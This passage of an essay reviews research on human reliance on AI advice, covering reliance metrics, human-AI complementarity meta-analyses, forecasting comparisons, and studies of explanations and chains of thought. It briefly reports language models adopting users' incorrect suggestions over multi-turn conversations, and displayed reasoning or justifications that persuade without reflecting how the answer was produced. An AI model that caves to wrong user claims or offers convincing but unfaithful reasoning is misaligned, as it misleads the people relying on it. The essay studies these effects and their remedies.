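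Answering first might also make people reluctant to change their answers. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, showing some the AI's prediction at once and others only after they had made their own. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. Another limitation of this research is that 20 of the 22 studies recruited people with no special knowledge of the task, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply well to a surgeon who uses the same system every day.

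### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are based on the outcome of each decision. A patient who follows a system that is right 95% of the time therefore counts as having overrelied on it when it is wrong, even if following it was sensible.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that judging case by case can also lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But in the individual cases, most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. The same contradiction appears in the 100 cases, where the person ends up with 16 of the AI's wrong answers and rejects only six of its right ones,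 yet would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example this is 30/40, or 75%. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it. This requires four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always using whichever source is better overall (80% in the example).
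- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing between the two sources case by case.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score if they have to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- The *actual score* is what the person achieved (78%).

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

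If the information in the 100 cases is good enough for an ideal decision-maker to choose perfectly, the benchmark is 90%. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, exactly as often as the person did, so the reliance loss is zero and the whole 12-point shortfall is discrimination loss. Persuading this person to follow the AI every time would gain only two points. To gain the other ten, they would have to get better at telling when the AI is right. A more wary person who never accepts a wrong correction, but accepts only 15 of the 30 right ones, would score 75%. Their shortfall is all reliance loss, so they would only need to be persuaded to follow the AI more often.

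Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI of similar ability. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the advice didn't improve the results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because the explanations led people to overrely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so general warnings to trust the AI less would have done little good.

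How much a person could have gained depends on whether anything in the cases reveals which source is right. Guo and colleagues' main calculations probably set the benchmark too high, because they give the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, though a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that on one set of 717 items, the better of two AI models was right 53.4% of the time and people working alone 46.1%. Perfect selection between human and AI answers would have reached 70.4%, but the best automatic selection method scored 53.4%, the same as using the AI for everything. When people fall short of perfect selection, they may have missed useful clues, or there may have been none.

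### Scoring a conversation

These measures require a question with a right answer, a first answer from the person, and a single piece of advice to accept or reject. Conversations with chatbots often have none of these. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help write a complaint to a landlord, keeps two of its paragraphs, rewrites a third and deletes a legal claim that looks doubtful. A researcher could check the legal claims, but there is no correct letter to compare with the tenant's, and the tenant had no draft before asking. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for such output.

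The advice can also change during the conversation. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 language models on medical questions and found that they became more likely to adopt an incorrect suggestion as a conversation went on. If a patient persuades a chatbot of a wrong diagnosis and then accepts it, it is hard to say whether they relied too much on the chatbot or on themselves. Scoring every message as a separate case does not solve this problem, because messages in a conversation depend on the ones before them. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that 1,000 such messages may therefore contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent cases.

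One partial solution is to let people talk freely with the AI about questions with known answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o got 71% alone and raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39% alone but raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, which they could hardly have done by copying its answers.

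Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to data from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. These people achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect selection would have given, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. One would expect this contrast if the AI was closer to a partner in the conversations and to an oracle in the other experiments, but it isn't conclusive because the questions and the AI systems also differed. Some of the gain in the conversations may also have come from better prompting, since people could rephrase a question until the AI got it right.

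The conversations also showed that answering the questions well and working well with an AI are partly separate abilities. The highest correlation Riedl and Weidmann found between the two was 0.64. An employer therefore can't tell how well somebody works with an AI just by testing them without one.

### Are people and AI better together?

The strictest standard for a person working with an AI is complementarity, or doing better together than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided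 by the standard deviation of the scores.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Researchers who compare people only with and without AI can therefore report a large benefit even when the AI would have been more accurate alone. There were also signs that researchers had been more likely to publish results in which AI helped people, so 0.64 may be too high.

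The results varied widely. Combinations lost accuracy on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They showed a small gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Whether people or the AI were better alone made a larger difference. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

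Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on the AI.

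That may be true, but simple arithmetic would produce some of the same pattern. Suppose the person from the 100 cases, who is right 60% of the time alone, works with three different AI systems and always has a relative AI reliance of 0.8 and a relative self-reliance of 0.4:

| AI alone | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Person with AI | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
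| **60%** | 40 | 20 | 20 | 64% | 80% |
| **80%** | 50 | 30 | 10 | 78% | 90% |
| **92%** | 56 | 36 | 4 | 86.4% | 96% |

With the weakest AI, the person achieves complementarity. With the strongest, they are far more accurate than before but 5.6 points less accurate than the AI, although they judge its advice no worse. The same habits lose more accuracy as the AI improves, because there are more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to catch. But the AI's accuracy doesn't explain everything. With these habits, and with errors independent of the AI's, the people in the bird experiment would have reached only about 79%. They reached 90%, so they must have been much better at choosing, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

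Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation.

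The second figure is based on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included the AI working alone. People also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies had results in the same direction, so the shortfall is probably real for the kinds of task that researchers have studied. It may not apply to every kind of use, since Riedl and Weidmann's participants did better with GPT-4o than it did alone. These averages also don't measure what people learned or forgot. Someone who scores slightly below the AI today may be maintaining a skill that they will need when it fails.

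### How quickly comparisons go out of date

Since so much depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone, a result can become obsolete when the AI improves. Forecasting is a clear example. The forecasting site Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores from each round:

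| Round | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| **Third quarter of 2024** | 11.3 |
| **Fourth quarter of 2024** | 8.9 |
| **First quarter of 2025** | 17.7 |
| **Second quarter of 2025** | 20.03 |
| **Spring 2026** | 1.25 |
| **Summer 2026** | 0.26 |

The lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Based on the trend in mid-2025, one would have expected the professionals to pull further ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a user who picked a bot at random would have had a much worse adviser than the best bots.

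Other evidence suggests that the gap has closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his claim of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes that AI has caught up in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It also cites a statement by Metaculus that its own professional forecasters had led by a large margin in every round,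 but this was no longer true in 2026.

A professional who overrode the bots in spring 2025 was probably right to do so more often than not, but a year later the same habit could easily have lost as much accuracy as it gained. The professional's opinion still has value. If the professional and the bots are now about equally accurate and make different mistakes, they resemble the person and the 60% AI in the table above, where even someone fairly poor at judging advice does better with the AI than either would alone.

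## Why people accept wrong AI answers and reject right ones

Long before chatbots, psychologists had found that people rely too much on machines in some conditions and too little in others. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking. A pilot with this bias might shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, or miss a fire because no light did. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked the problem to trust, since people check an aid less as they come to trust it. People therefore tend to miss the rare errors of an aid that is nearly always right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people overrelied less when held accountable for their accuracy.

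The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when they would do better to continue. But in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that on structured tasks people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. The findings are compatible because people tend to rely on a system until they have seen it fail.

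Both tendencies seem to appear with chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In one of the four experiments, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and people learned the right answer after each conversation. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human 50%. By the fifth question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90%, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Making mistakes therefore cut the AI's lead over humans from 33 percentage points to 10. People were right to lose faith in it, because an adviser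 who is right on half of all two-option questions does no better than chance.

The AI's lead may have had little to do with a preference for machines. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, but this belief made no clear difference to how often the adviser persuaded them. Preferring AI advice also doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

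### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

The most detailed evidence on accepting wrong AI answers comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, and the task is to find the price of the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but most people first think it costs 20 cents, which would make the notebook $2.20 and the total $2.40.

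In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short rationale. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

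The 79.8% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. People consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42% of the problems where it was set to be wrong, but their accuracy on those problems was only 14.3 points lower than that of people working alone. If the chatbot didn't affect their other answers, about a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right one. They would have gotten the other two-thirds wrong anyway, probably often with the same tempting answer. Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's, so it's impossible to tell which wrong answers replaced right ones.

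Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some of this increase was justified. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people who had it scored about 51%, more than five points higher than people without it. But both groups were overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points with the chatbot, compared with about 20 without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

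### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. On one problem that everybody did without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People barely distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and the time limit had no reliable effect on this. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. So when the chatbot was right, they did much better than people with no time limit did on the problem without it.

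In Study 3, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% instead of 87.6%. These participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas a general warning about AI might have made them reject more of both. Because they received both money and feedback, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

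### Is "cognitive surrender" the right name?

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberation, which they call *cognitive surrender*. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a task but keeps thinking. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that in cognitive surrender the person adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred."

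The participants have a good defence. Nobody had warned them that the chatbot was wrong on about half the problems, and in ordinary life it wouldn't have been. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got nearly all easy prompts right, so somebody who expects a chatbot to solve a short puzzle is usually correct. Access can also pay even when the chatbot is poor. If it is right on a share *p* of the problems, a person with Study 1's habits can expect to score

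71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*)

This is better than the 45.8% that people got alone whenever *p* is above about 36%. The same calculation for Study 3 gives different thresholds:

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Access helps if the chatbot is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| **Study 3, no money or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
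| **Study 3, money and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The threshold is highest in the last row because people who tried harder had more right answers to lose. The 64.2% comes from one problem per person, so the true threshold could be well above or below 53%. The calculation also assumes people would keep the same habits with a better or worse chatbot.

However, reasonable trust in a source with a good reputation doesn't explain very well why participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers, because these problems were easy to check. A patient can't verify a diagnosis and has to go by the doctor's record, but anyone can add $2.20 to 20 cents. The participants in Study 3 who had money at stake and saw their mistakes as they went along had both a reason to check and a warning that the chatbot was unreliable, and they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

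My view of the evidence would be the same if the label were milder, but the label does claim more than the experiments measured.

When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases across the studies) and successfully correcting it as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. This rule counts people as surrendering even if they read the chatbot's rationale carefully and found it convincing, or had already thought of the same wrong answer themselves. People had to open the chat and ask to get the AI's answer, and the experiments didn't test whether they failed to notice that they were letting it decide for them.

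The studies show that many people followed the chatbot without doing a check they could have done. Money and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, which suggests that they could still check but mostly weren't doing so. Shaw and Nave say that surrender needn't be irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

### Why a bad record often goes unnoticed

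If people had really stopped judging the AI, its past mistakes shouldn't matter to them. Jones and colleagues tested this with students, who had instructions saying that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The adviser, GPT-4.5, argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the experiment that gives the clearest comparison, the fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. It changed the student's mind this often:

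| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Student learned the right answer each time** | 67% | 21% |
| **Student got no feedback** | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback used it to judge whether to rely on the AI. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the AI less persuasive, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, which ended on a question the student was unsure about, the difference was even smaller. Without feedback, the AI persuaded 90% of students after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

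This suggests that people over-rely on AI more because they lack evidence to judge its answers than because they refuse to judge them. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late, ambiguous or missing. A jobseeker who follows a chatbot's advice on a CV and hears nothing back can't tell whether the advice was bad or 200 other people applied. Even clear feedback doesn't fully solve the problem. When students were unsure about the last question, 61% still switched to the answer of an AI they had just seen fail four times, compared with about 40% who might have switched by chance.

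Another of the results counts against surrender. Some students saw only a bare message giving the AI's answer, with no conversation. The bare message changed 17% of minds on the last question and conversation changed 42%. If people simply adopted whatever an AI told them, the message should have worked about as well. The students seem to have been weighing arguments, and the arguments were good enough to fool them. (The instructions did describe the bare message as a hint from an "experimental" assistant, which may have put some of them off.)

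Students could sometimes spot a bad argument too. The early conversations were about questions they felt sure of, and when the AI disagreed with them, students without feedback accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones. The earlier experiments found no such difference on questions people were unsure about. People who know something about a subject can check an argument against what they know, so they are worst at catching errors on the questions they most need help with.

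### Why people reject right answers

Confidence in their own answers protects people from false claims but also makes them resist true ones. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the surer people were of their first answer, the less often they changed it after seeing the AI's. Among students who got no feedback and were confident in a wrong answer, about three-quarters kept it when the AI's message gave only the right answer. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study also mostly kept their wrong answers about hotel reviews when the AI was right.

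These participants all committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's could turn to the chatbot first. That may partly explain why one group looks stubborn and the other credulous. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy when they varied whether people answered before or after seeing the advice. People also discount human advice. According to Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review, they typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although moving halfway would be more accurate.

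Trusting AI more leads people to reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones, so it is not a remedy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, it helped to think that the question would be difficult for a chatbot. A person can judge this correctly for one question without becoming suspicious of the chatbot's answer to the next.

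People can also miss a right answer by never asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants got 29% of the problems wrong when the chatbot was set to be right. They consulted it and rejected its right answer on about 4% of all the problems, so at least 25 of the 29 percentage points came from problems on which they hadn't asked. With a chatbot that was right 96% of the time, people with these habits would score about 69%. They would get far more problems wrong by not asking than by following its mistakes. Not asking may still be the better choice for a student who is there to practise.

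### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI affects whether people decline to answer when they can't tell what's right. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, and participants could always decline to answer. One question asked which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota, but the AI suggested a Fiat 500. The researchers chose details that few people would have written about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

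In some conditions participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The share of questions on which they declined was:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1a** | 36% | 6% |
| **Study 1b** | 44% | 3% |
| **Study 2, no money at stake** | 17% | 1% |
| **Study 2, money at stake** | 21% | 2% |
| **Study 3, no money at stake** | 32% | 2% |
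| **Study 3, money at stake** | 41% | 8% |
| **Study 4, no money at stake** | 35% | 1% |
| **Study 4, money at stake** | 39% | 7% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results, and the effect was about the same as when people had to request it. In Study 2, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, while the share of questions people got right fell from 28% to 10%.

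Money made people more careful. They asked the AI for advice less often and got more questions right than other AI users, but they still seldom declined to answer. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the averages in Study 2, people with AI would have lost more than six cents per question. People without AI would have lost a little over one cent, because they also guessed too much.

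Participants who followed the AI's advice may still have been delegating sensibly, because they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. But someone who reasonably thinks a source is right 90% of the time should answer confidently instead of saying "I don't know". Newer models often got most of the six questions right, although all three that the researchers tried failed on Monica's car. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually correct.

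The fall in right answers is harder to defend. Some people must have dropped an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly, so the AI didn't just fill gaps where people would otherwise have declined to answer. People also ended up much surer, though one would expect a conflict between their own memory and a chatbot's answer to make them less sure. Users could try to avoid this by deciding whether they know the answer before looking at the AI's, though that is hard when the AI's answer is already on the screen.

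### What workers report about their own thinking

Film trivia and pen-and-notebook puzzles are unlike most people's work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking.

Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in their experiments. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But a survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Workers may feel confident because they use AI for routine tasks, which need little thought with or without it. Thinking less also isn't always a loss, since someone who spends less thought on wording a meeting reminder has probably lost nothing of value.

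Self-reports are also a doubtful measure of critical thinking, because workers can't report bad answers they accepted without noticing. People's later descriptions of an AI can be a poor guide to how they used it. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times changed students' minds on the last question about as often as one that had been right four times. Yet in a survey after that last conversation, students rated the adviser that had been wrong as having made more mistakes.

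## Explanations, stated confidence and disagreement

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who got no feedback had to judge the AI by the conversation alone, as most chatbot users must. Users can read the AI's explanation, notice how sure it sounds, and object to see whether it changes its answer. These checks help only if they give different results for right answers than for wrong ones.

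### Explanations that persuade

Researchers hoped that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes, since the reasons for a wrong answer should look bad. In early experiments, people did make better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments had been more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

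In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. One experiment, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, used questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). In another, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone got 82% right, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, they got 88%.

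On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, the explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects mostly cancelled out. The LSAT result is easy to understand, because one of the researchers had written arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at the same length as those for the right ones.

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with responses from a made-up model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants submitted the same answer as Theta this often:

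| What Theta provided | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **Answer and explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **Answer and links to sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **Answer, explanation and links** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links in the experiment were genuine and mostly relevant, which users can't always count on.

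Explanations also revealed some mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, about whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, included population figures that implied a share closer to half. People agreed with 70% of the answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83% of those that came with consistent ones.

A persuasive explanation does more harm the more often the AI is wrong. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had kept the same habits, they would have answered about 75% of questions correctly with explanations, 71% with links alone and 65% with bare answers. Explanations that lead people to believe nearly every answer are useful when nearly all the answers are right, but they don't help people spot the 5% that are wrong.

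### Explanations that people can check

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether 8,051 is a prime number. The first answers no, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The second answers yes, because 8,051 is odd, doesn't end in 5, and isn't divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 14.

Finding the factors 83 and 97 takes a while, but checking them takes one multiplication. Every statement in the second explanation is true and easy to confirm, but the answer is wrong. The explanation rules out only 2, 3 and 5 as divisors, and a proper argument for "yes" would have to rule out all 24 primes up to 89. A reader who confirms each statement may feel that they have checked the answer when they haven't.

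Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They think it hardly matters for this purpose whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI worked. They reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 included no clear case of an explanation producing that result. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

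The clearest experimental support comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to say which exit a maze led to and were shown an AI's suggestion. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, where finding the way alone was hard work, but not in small or medium ones.

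Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried writing out the route beside the maze as "left, left, up, right". This contained the same information as the highlighting, but it didn't reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. People seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance in another experiment. An explanation is therefore unlikely to help if checking it takes as long as solving the problem, which may be why so many earlier experiments found no benefit.

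Some explanations from language models do pass this test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) returned to LSAT questions, this time with explanations written by a language model. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still failed to correct more than half of the mistakes. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an explanation against the text.

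More accurate models don't necessarily give explanations that make their mistakes easier to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after reading its justifications. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure. This may be partly because the mistakes a strong model still makes are subtle.

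Training can make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues studied one small model, Tulu, before and after developers trained it on human preferences between responses. They looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that AI raters had accepted when they saw no justification. Reading the justification led the raters to reject 72% of these answers before Tulu's preference training and 60% after it. Justifications didn't help in a check with 19 students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one.

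Zhu and colleagues found that rewording the justifications made no difference, but adding new information did. For mathematics, they compared each solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so that inconsistencies showed up. For factual questions, they added the results of outside fact-checking. A user can do a rough version of the comparison by asking the same question again in a new conversation.

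### Reasoning on display

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. The reasoning shown may not be what produced the answer.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that such displays encourage people to see a mind at work and to defer to it. A line such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" reads like a person thinking. In their account, this human-like wording makes the AI seem like something one could defer to, and users have a reason to defer when they believe it knows more than they do. They don't claim that the wording is enough on its own, and most people would not let someone calculate a drug dose just because that person can think.

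Lack and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AI explanations conflicted with known medical facts. Some participants reported that "the model must know something I don't", treating a warning sign as evidence of superior knowledge. Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs, but their paper is a conceptual argument rather than an experiment.

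A small experiment gives some idea of whether that advice is sound. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to very hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. They accepted this many:

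| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| **Full chain of thought** | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| **Summary of the chain of thought** | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't show this for the full chain of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better. They recommend giving arguments for and against the answer, which is sensible. But each group had only 25 people, so the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance.

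People were also poor judges of which explanation showed how the AI had worked. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding this in 83% of cases and the full chain of thought in only 57%, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument after the answer was fixed. Lack and colleagues are right that users misread these texts, but discouraging people from asking for reasons seems to go too far, since the reasons helped in this experiment and on the LSAT questions.

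The flaw readers most often overlook is a missing step, as in the argument that 8,051 is prime. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI's moral judgment of it, and a chain of thought in which the researchers had sometimes planted a flaw. About 69% noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed that a crucial step was missing. Since 16% also reported an error in reasoning that had none, the 39% probably includes some lucky guesses. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in model reasoning they had not altered.

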